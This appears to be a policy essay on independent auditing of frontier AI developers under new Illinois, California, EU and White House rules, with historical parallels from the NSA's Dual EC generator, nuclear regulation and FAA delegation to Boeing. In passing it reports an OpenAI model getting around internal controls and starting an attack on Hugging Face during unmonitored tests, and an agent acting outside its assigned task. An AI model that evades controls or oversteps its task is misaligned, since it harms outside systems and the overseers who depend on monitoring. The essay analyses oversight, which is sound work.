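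### Why OpenAI and Anthropic might support it

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Chicago Tribune column, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law is easy to explain without assuming bad faith or unusual virtue. The law exempts smaller companies, lets each developer choose its auditor, and has the auditor judge the developer mostly against a framework the developer wrote. OpenAI's plan for federal law, published four days after the bill passed, includes much the same kind of audit. Anthropic's federal plan would let developers certify their own compliance, so its support for the Illinois law is slightly better evidence of good faith, because it accepted a check that it hadn't proposed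 to Congress.

Malackowski and Malackowski also argue that the statute requires an audit by a profession that does not exist yet. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Accounting firms have auditing experience and organizations like METR have the technical expertise, but few have both. A shortage of qualified auditors would make it easier for a developer to justify hiring a firm it already knows.

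### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 requires California to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405's independence rules are much better than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't check a system it helped to build. It also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate for a job with the client. If it had applied, that rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A broader rule bars any financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's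 independence. The bill doesn't expressly forbid a fee that depends on the findings, but the broader rule would probably cover it.

Licensed accountants and their firms count as satisfying these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. This spares them a second set of similar rules, but any weakness in the accountancy standards carries over to their AI audits.

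AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access, but it requires the auditor to describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it was given. Those descriptions would be a valuable warning to the public, but the report goes to the client, which doesn't have to publish it.

SB 813 covers a smaller group of auditors called independent verification organizations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating them. The law explicitly states that no company has to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

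The organizations can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. Assessments can be expensive even without labor costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted on McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

A developer may still want an audit because, under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's AI system. This also gives the developer an incentive to look for an auditor who is unlikely to find problems.

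Under either California law, a developer could skip the audit. It could also hire a friendly auditor with no disqualifying tie, restrict what the auditor saw and keep the report private. Illinois requires audits, but its independence rules are looser than California's. AB 1405 appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law, so its rules would not apply to an audit done to comply with Illinois law.

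### What changed in the California drafts

The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to rebut.

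By January 2026 legislators had replaced that scheme with a state commission. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for the California Senate Rules Committee, lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft required the commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for advanced safety. Both had to include criteria for judging whether a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose.

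Legislators then removed the commission and its standards. The final law instead has a state agency consider existing standards, including those from AI companies, and convene working groups. These groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The last changes also dropped a requirement that verification organizations have no financial dependence on the companies they assess, and allowed these organizations to charge the companies.

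These changes only partly favored industry. Developers lost the legal protection that would have helped them most, but they also avoided standards that someone else would have written.

Legislators also weakened AB 1405 in some ways and strengthened it in others. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars it only during the audit. An auditor who hopes for an offer the week after signing has nearly the same incentive to be lenient as one who already has the offer. A reasonable objection to the longer ban is that it would have shrunk a small pool of experts. Legislators also replaced a flat ban on financial interests with a test of whether an interest would impair independence. They strengthened the bill by adding the bans on auditors checking their own work and negotiating for a job during the audit, and the duty to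 report gaps in access.

The drafts do not record who requested any of these changes, so blaming OpenAI or Anthropic for the weaker passages would be a guess. Supporting the final California bills would have burdened either company very little, since neither law gives developers a new duty. That support would therefore be weaker evidence of sincerity than their support for the Illinois audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, reports that the chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts do. The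 bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025), and legislators revived it in 2026.

Bennett had a good point about standards, whatever the chamber's motive. A registration number mostly shows that an auditor filed its paperwork, and the final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The commission in the earlier draft of SB 813 could have supplied those standards, so removing it left her objection largely unanswered.

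### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* relies more on evaluating models than on auditing paperwork. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the act.

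The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions to the code's requirement that signatories have independent external evaluators test their models. A developer can rely on tests by its own staff if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a developer can't hire experts who aren't available. But the judgment that two models are similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, and benchmark scores may be a poor guide to what an agent does outside its assigned task, which is where AISI found a problem with GPT-6 Astra. The second exception gives developers a reason not to search hard for experts, unless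 the regulator checks how hard they looked.

The first draft gave the EU's own AI Office as an example of an outside evaluator, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Under the final rule, the developer appoints the evaluator. A developer could therefore comply by choosing a friendly evaluator, as long as that evaluator was qualified and independent. A developer that qualified for an exception wouldn't need an outside evaluator. The European rule still has one advantage over the Illinois audit, because an evaluator who tests the model can find a danger missing from the developer's framework.

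The voluntary White House accord of September 29 is much looser. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, including some to keep their models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". At each company, an internal team is to check the controls, an independent outsider to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

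The accord doesn't define "independent" in its auditing clause, and the clause has no rules on fees, access or publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed common auditor or set testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". A signatory could choose a friendly auditor, show it very little and still claim to have kept its promise.

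The accord concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so without defining "independent", the law would have the same gaps. The board committee could be an improvement, since managers would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to directors, but the company decides who sits on the committee.

### Auditing against a standard the developer wrote

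Even a fully independent auditor can only apply the standard it is given. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), also called for an auditor to check whether each developer had complied with its own safety protocol.

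Suppose one developer promises to monitor every training run and test, but monitors only 95% of them. Another promises to monitor only the models it sells, and always does. An honest auditor would report a deviation by the first developer and none by the second, even though the first is probably safer. A more thorough audit would only make this result more certain. The first developer could also get a clean report the following year by promising less.

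Under the Illinois act, a developer can change its framework at any time without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must address ten topics, such as cybersecurity, outside assessments and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. An auditor could object if one were missing, but the act sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The auditor's recommendations can cover only how the developer could better ensure compliance.

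OpenAI was not monitoring the tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began. An Illinois auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's framework covered models that get around internal controls, and whether OpenAI did what it had promised. If OpenAI hadn't promised in the framework to monitor those tests, the auditor would have had no deviation to report.

These audits would still be worth having. The watchdog's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, and an auditor with access to the records could have given an informed answer. Audits also make it riskier for a developer to publish an impressive promise and quietly ignore it. If every large developer has to publish a framework and an audit of it, legislators can compare the frameworks and see which are weak.

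Someone other than the developer then has to raise the standard. Starting in 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act. The audit section doesn't give the agency power to reject a framework as too weak.

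## The NSA as codebreaker and author of encryption standards

The NSA is probably the closest historical parallel to a developer that writes its own safety standard. In the early 2000s, it designed part of a public encryption standard while also breaking foreign codes. NIST published the standard under its own name. NIST says that industry and other countries widely adopt the standards it writes for the government's unclassified systems, and that a 2002 law directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA.

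A codebreaking agency can make a standard stronger. In the 1970s, when NIST's predecessor was preparing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the NSA helped make unexplained changes to the cipher's internal tables. Outside cryptographers suspected sabotage, but they later found the changes blocked an attack they hadn't known about. The NSA also pressed for a key of only 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so searching all 56-bit keys takes 256 times fewer tries than searching all 64-bit keys.

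VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisers, includes differing expert views on the shorter key. Edward Felten of Princeton knew of no technical justification for it, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that it made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time. Whatever the reason for the shorter key, the NSA strengthened one part of DES and weakened another, and for years outsiders couldn't tell which was which.

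### How the generator became a standard

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. A computer usually makes them by collecting a little physical randomness and stretching it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was one of four random number generators in a standard that NIST published in June 2006. The NSA designed it, but Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, three cryptographers who wrote a history of the generator, *Dual EC* (2015), know of no document published at the time that named the NSA as its source. It was an odd choice for a standard because it ran thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen had warned NIST that its output was measurably biased.

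The generator was already an international standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well advanced on a draft standard without Dual EC, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the generator. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

### How the suspected back door works

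Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third, so multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together. Computing sP is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP for the curves in the standard.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its internal state. To produce output, it computes the point sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and releases the rest. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next state.

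Now suppose that someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. From an output, leaving aside the dropped bits for a moment, they can use the curve's equation to recover the point sQ. (The equation allows two values of y, but both lead to the same answer.) They multiply the point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so they can calculate everything it will produce from then on.

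The same trick works with ordinary numbers. If Q were 5 and P were 15, d would be 3. A state of 7 would give an output of 35 and a next state of 105, and someone who saw the 35 could multiply it by 3 to get 105. Anyone could find d in this example by dividing P by Q, but nobody has a practical way to do that division on the curve.

Dropping 16 bits only slows the attacker, who can try all 65,536 ways to fill them in. About half aren't on the curve, leaving roughly 32,000 candidate states. The attacker runs the generator forward from each one and keeps the candidate that matches the next few bytes of real output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested this with curve points they had chosen themselves and found that 32 bytes of output always identified the state.

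Real software reveals less than that in one piece, so the attack takes longer. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment that they and other researchers ran on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The researchers didn't know d for the official points, so they substituted points for which they did. With 16 processors, they needed about two seconds to break a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security, and up to about an hour for another version. Breaking a connection made with Microsoft's library took a little over three hours at worst.

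Users could not tell whether anyone knew d. Some d exists for every Q, but a designer knows it only if they calculated Q from a secret number instead of picking Q at random. Testing doesn't reveal which they did, because the points look the same and the generator behaves identically. Users can only be reassured by seeing how the designer chose Q. For example, the designer could compute Q from a published phrase by a fixed method that anyone can repeat.

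In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied by email that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He wrote that Q could also have been generated openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

### From the warnings to the withdrawal

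Members of the American committee drafting a parallel standard knew by 2005 that a back door was possible. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST responded with an appendix that let users generate their own points. But the standard advised against doing so, and products had to use the NSA's points to pass the government's validation programme.

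That programme was a compliance audit, like the one Illinois now requires. A laboratory that did its job perfectly would have made sure that products contained the suspect points. At least one laboratory missed a fault in a validated version of the OpenSSL library, which failed its own self-test whenever anyone switched Dual EC on.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, made the problem widely known at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know whether the designer knew the secret number. They suggested dropping about half of each output instead of 16 bits, or generating a new random Q for each use. That November, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence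 that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers. That was true, but such evidence was unlikely to be public.

Most cryptographers considered Dual EC dead after 2007, but dozens of commercial libraries still offered it, and BSAFE used it by default. On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption. By September 10, NIST had advised against using Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the BSAFE default. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* removed the generator on April 21, 2014, and the final version followed in June 2015.

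### What is proven and what is inferred

The mathematics is certain, and NIST's staff have confirmed that the NSA supplied the generator. Johnson's email is good evidence that the NSA blocked a checkable way of choosing Q. According to a leaked document that Felten quotes, one of the programme's goals was to "influence policies, standards, and specification for commercial public key technologies".

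No public evidence proves that the NSA kept or used d. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reports that, according to the leaked documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. NIST's version lists two NIST employees as authors, so the claim can't be literally true of that version, though it may be true of the international one. Agencies also sometimes exaggerate their successes in internal documents.

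The experts on NIST's review panel heard the same briefings but reached different conclusions. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Lipner saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the generator. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, concluded that NIST had been negligent but that he had too little information to say whether it was complicit. The panel relied mostly on NIST's own reconstruction of events, and nobody from the NSA attended its main meeting.

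Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive arm from 2003 to 2011, gave the fullest defence in May 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, that he expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and that others were welcome to use their own points. His account is hard to reconcile with the validation rule, or with the payment to RSA Security if Reuters was right about it. He also said that nobody had generated their own points and shown that the attack worked in practice, but Bernstein and his co-authors had posted a paper doing that a month earlier.

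A revision in March 2007 adds to the suspicion. The 2006 version let users mix extra data into the state, which often broke the back door by accident. The revision added a step that made the back door work again. The step's official purpose was to protect past output if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done that better. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), written by some of the same researchers, proposes that the NSA noticed the damage and persuaded NIST to repair it. This theory fits the facts, but no published document confirms it.

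A deliberate back door seems the best explanation, mainly because the NSA declined to show that there wasn't one when doing so would have taken almost no effort. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume the worst from that refusal. But a secretive agency might keep its methods classified out of habit, so its refusal is weaker evidence than a shop's would be.

A NIST staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten also argued that a back door of this kind exposes users to criminals and foreign spies as well as to the NSA. His argument gained support in 2015, when Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual EC with a different point. Whoever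 did this didn't need the NSA's secret number, because they could choose their own.

### NIST's reforms and open competitions

NIST had trusted the NSA partly because it couldn't check the NSA's work. Felten reports that NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on staff when it adopted the generator. In July 2014, NIST's advisers recommended that it hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". They also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to the required dealings with the NSA where these hindered independent work. When the advisers adopted the report, their chairman, speaking of NIST's resources, said this was "mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

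NIST finalised new procedures in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. It had also told the reviewers that it would now acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions in the standards. This should help outsiders see which parts to scrutinise, but it doesn't give NIST the staff to scrutinise them itself. CAISI has much the same staffing problem with frontier developers.

The reviewers preferred a process that NIST had already used. In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for DES. It received 15 acceptable designs, published them, and let anyone, including the entrants, try to break them. It narrowed the field to five and in 2000 chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. AES is now a worldwide standard, and the US government uses it to protect classified data.

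Every entrant in such a contest has a conflict of interest, because each wants its own design to win. But each also gains by finding flaws in the others' designs and has the skill to find them. Their interests are probably opposed enough to meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition for competition to bring out the facts. The NSA had no such rival over Dual EC, because NIST's staff concentrated on the generators they had contributed.

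Competitions are expensive, and Preneel accepted that NIST couldn't run one for every standard. He suggested a lighter version for some areas. For AI, a government could invite rival designs for a hacking test or a monitoring system, and pay outsiders to try to defeat them. This would work less well for deciding which companies a law should cover, because no experiment can show that a $500 million revenue threshold is wrong in the way that breaking a cipher proves it weak.

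### Whether to split the agency

In December 2013, the President's Review Group, a panel appointed by President Obama, proposed removing the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, from the agency. According to the passage quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016), the directorate would have become a separate agency within the Defense Department, reporting to the cyber policy staff of the Secretary's office. The panel also wanted to let civilians lead the NSA and to separate it from Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, so that one person no longer ran both. According to Reason, the panel's proposals would have forbidden the NSA to engineer weaknesses into the encryption algorithms that protect global commerce.

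The argument for keeping offense and defense together is that attackers know best what needs defending. The NSA has said that its "twin missions complement each other" in detecting and preventing cyber threats. The changes to the tables in DES, for example, let the agency block an attack that outsiders hadn't yet discovered. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) credits the defensive directorate with years of work, mostly unnoticed by the public, to make civilian communications safer.

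The opposing argument is that a single director has to choose when the missions conflict. If the NSA finds a flaw in widely used software, its defensive staff want the flaw fixed, while its spies may want it left alone. The public never learns how often each side prevails. A separate defensive agency would at least have its own chief to argue for the fix, but it might hear about fewer flaws because the spies would have less reason to share them.

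In February 2016 the NSA instead announced a reorganisation, NSA21, that merged its defensive directorate into its intelligence operations. Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* asked how an organisation could create strong encryption standards after being absorbed by one that spends heavily on breaking them. Curtis Dukes, the head of the defensive directorate, said that "the mission will continue" (CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*). In October 2019 the NSA partly reversed the merger by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head, who still reported to the director in charge of the spying.

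The history of Dual EC suggests that this kind of internal separation achieves little. The NSA had a separate defensive directorate when NIST adopted the generator, but by his account George, the directorate's technical director, asked for it to go into the standard. Outsiders who trusted the directorate more than the NSA's spies would have been wrongly reassured. A safety team inside an AI company may be sincere, but legislators have a similar reason not to treat its endorsement of the company's proposal as independent.

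### Where the parallel fails

The NSA stood to gain secret access, while a developer gains mainly from sales. If the NSA did plant a back door, it needed to keep the flaw hidden, so it had a reason to suppress discussion of how it chose Q. A developer that wants a rule to burden its rivals has to put the burden in the text, where the rivals can read it. OpenAI and Anthropic published their federal plans under their own names, and Khan could check OpenAI's line by line for what was missing, which nobody could have done with Q.

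The NSA and an AI developer also have different reasons to care about weak rules. A back door that only the NSA could use would have done the agency little harm as long as nobody found it. A developer has some interest in rules that work, because it can expect lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws if its agents cause a disaster under a weak standard.

The parallel fits better for the evidence behind the proposals, much of which outsiders can't check. NIST could have removed its doubts about Q in an afternoon by generating a new point in public, but a legislator who doubts a developer's hacking test needs someone with access to the model to rerun it.

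## Splitting promotion from safety regulation in nuclear power and aviation

The proposed split of the NSA never happened, but in 1974 Congress did split the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996 it took a smaller step in aviation by removing the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the industry it regulates, without creating a new agency. Both were attempts at separation of functions, which means giving conflicting roles to different bodies, or to parts of one body, that each have their own command, budget and incentives. The nuclear split probably worked better because Congress also gave the new regulator its own experts.

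### The Atomic Energy Commission's three jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 as the manager of a government monopoly. According to Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (2000), a 1954 law gave it three jobs: continue making nuclear weapons, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of that power. Walker was the official historian of the agency that took over regulation, so he had some reason to be hard on the AEC, but he credits it with taking safety seriously. Its commissioners knew that one accident could destroy the young industry. They also feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead and that strict rules would scare off the companies they needed to build reactors.

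The conflict became obvious in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces new fuel as it runs, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that too little was known to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it confidential.

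That August the commissioners granted a construction permit by three votes to one. The decision could be defended, because the AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the outside experts and the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could run the reactor. But Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, and that waiting "might delay a very important program". In Walker's account, officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build reactors.

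The congressional committee's staff then considered creating separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the expert panel permanent in 1957 and required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications. This made the panel's warnings harder to hide, but the same commissioners could still overrule them.

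The AEC kept hiding other warnings. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested the emergency system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. They used a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break as the coolant and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC withheld the result from the public and even from the congressional committee while hurrying to write interim rules. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it wanted the president's support for breeder reactors.

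When the news got out, the AEC had to hold hearings that took up 135 days and led to only small, though important, rule changes. The secrecy probably hurt the agency more than the tests did.

The AEC also spent much more on promoting nuclear power than on regulating it. In 1969 it spent $9 million on regulation, or 3.8% of its combined budget for regulating and developing civilian reactors, according to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to split the agency. The share had risen to 14% by 1974. Walker reports that the regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while their caseload grew by about 600%.

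### What the nuclear split changed

By 1974 critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon also wanted a separate agency, but mainly because he hoped it would license plants faster during the energy crisis. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the AEC should be split. President Ford signed the split into law on October 11, 1974, and the AEC's two successors began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, while a research agency that later merged into the Department of Energy took over promotion and weapons.

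The Nixon administration's bill would have left the regulatory division unchanged and allowed it to use only the research agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The regulator would then have had to judge reactors using research from the people who were promoting them. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought the bill would leave the separation incomplete. It proposed a research office with its own staff, access to the research agency's laboratories, and most of the 54 people who then managed the Atomic Energy Commission's safety research.

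The AEC had already separated its functions internally, with a regulatory division and a panel of outside experts, but both answered to commissioners who also had to promote reactors. After the split, the NRC had the final say on safety, which Walker thinks made its judgements harder to override. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a reassuring AEC-commissioned study of reactor accidents. An agency responsible for persuading the public to accept nuclear power would probably have found that harder.

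Two months later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A small valve had stuck open and the operators misread the signs. Both the AEC and the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. Separating promotion from regulation had removed one reason to ignore a danger, but the regulators still had to work out which dangers to look for. The NRC then tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, and set up an office to study operating data.

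People who thought the NRC was still too close to the industry could point to its later decisions. After the Three Mile Island accident, it required utilities to prepare evacuation plans with state and local governments. New York and Massachusetts tried to block two finished plants by refusing to take part. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule so that it could assess a plan written by the utility alone, and then licensed one of the plants, Seabrook in New Hampshire. An opponent could call this capture, since the NRC removed the main obstacle that a safety rule posed to licensing. But without the change, a neighbouring state could have closed a plant by refusing to plan for an accident there, so one decision like this can't settle whether a regulator has been captured.

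Others thought the NRC too restrictive. Atomic Insights, a blog about nuclear power, says many observers see the end of the AEC as a major turning point for the technology. Utilities ordered no new plants between 1978 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and Walker thinks complicated licensing was a major deterrent. But complaints about licensing predate the split. While the AEC was still promoting reactors, its average time to issue a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The accidents also turned many people against nuclear power. Separation may have slowed the industry somewhat, but it is hard to attribute most of the decline to it.

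### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety requirements before airlines can fly it. The agency lets manufacturers do much of this work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which some of a company's employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. Good Morning America reports that Congress mandated the programme, and Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal among manufacturers.

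The FAA has sensible reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. The engineers who design an aircraft usually know it best, and the FAA would need many more specialists to repeat their work. Congress also wanted faster certification. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that a 2018 law told the FAA to reduce delays, in part by making full use of delegation. According to the U.S. Code, the FAA once had to "delegate fully" the functions agreed with each company. The 2018 law came too late to affect the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, but it shows that Congress was pushing for more delegation.

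Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, a piece of flight-control software. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had rushed the aircraft to compete with Airbus. AirInsight quotes their finding that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had in several instances "failed to disclose important information to the FAA" that could have made the aircraft safer. Some of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing.

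The evidence of pressure on these employees is strong but less complete. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020), but such letters are not findings. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers a 2016 survey on undue pressure, so the problem had come up before either crash. A later report by the Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer named Kucera who had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare the same engines to pass. It also describes "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff in the 737 MAX programme and says that an FAA office was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing.

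An employee in Kucera's position can feel pressure without being threatened, because he knows who pays him and which result his colleagues are waiting for. Congress removed a conflict from the FAA's mission in 1996, but the same conflict remained in the jobs of the people who did much of the agency's checking.

The FAA also failed when it did have the expertise. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Hiring more experts would have helped the FAA find what Boeing's employees did not disclose, but it would not have stopped managers from overruling them.

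### The 2020 aviation reforms

In December 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's delegation of aircraft certification without ending it, and repealed the agency's duty to "delegate fully". The FAA can no longer delegate certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" of a critical component, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. It must also directly authorise the employees who act for it, as Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports, and assign them FAA safety advisers.

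Manufacturers' supervisors now face civil penalties if they put undue pressure on employees who do work for the FAA. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* adds that the law also ordered an independent review of Boeing's ability to do the FAA's work. Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* describes a later FAA notice that requires companies to survey these employees anonymously every year about pressure and to give them direct lines of communication to the FAA.

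The ban on delegating novel features is probably the most useful of these reforms, because outsiders know least about new designs and mistakes in them are hardest to foresee. But it depends on the FAA having staff who understand those features. If FAA staff have to ask Boeing how a feature works and what could go wrong with it, the agency is still relying mostly on Boeing's judgement.

The same would apply to an AI regulator with a strict mandate but no staff able to test a model. This is a weakness of Anthropic's aviation-style proposal, under which the agency would rely heavily on reports from developers and their evaluators. CAISI's small budget is worrying for the same reason.

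### Who decides inside OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, management decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different departments recommends safeguards, which top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to Goryachev, a commentator on AI governance, the advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, and the leadership then makes the final decision.

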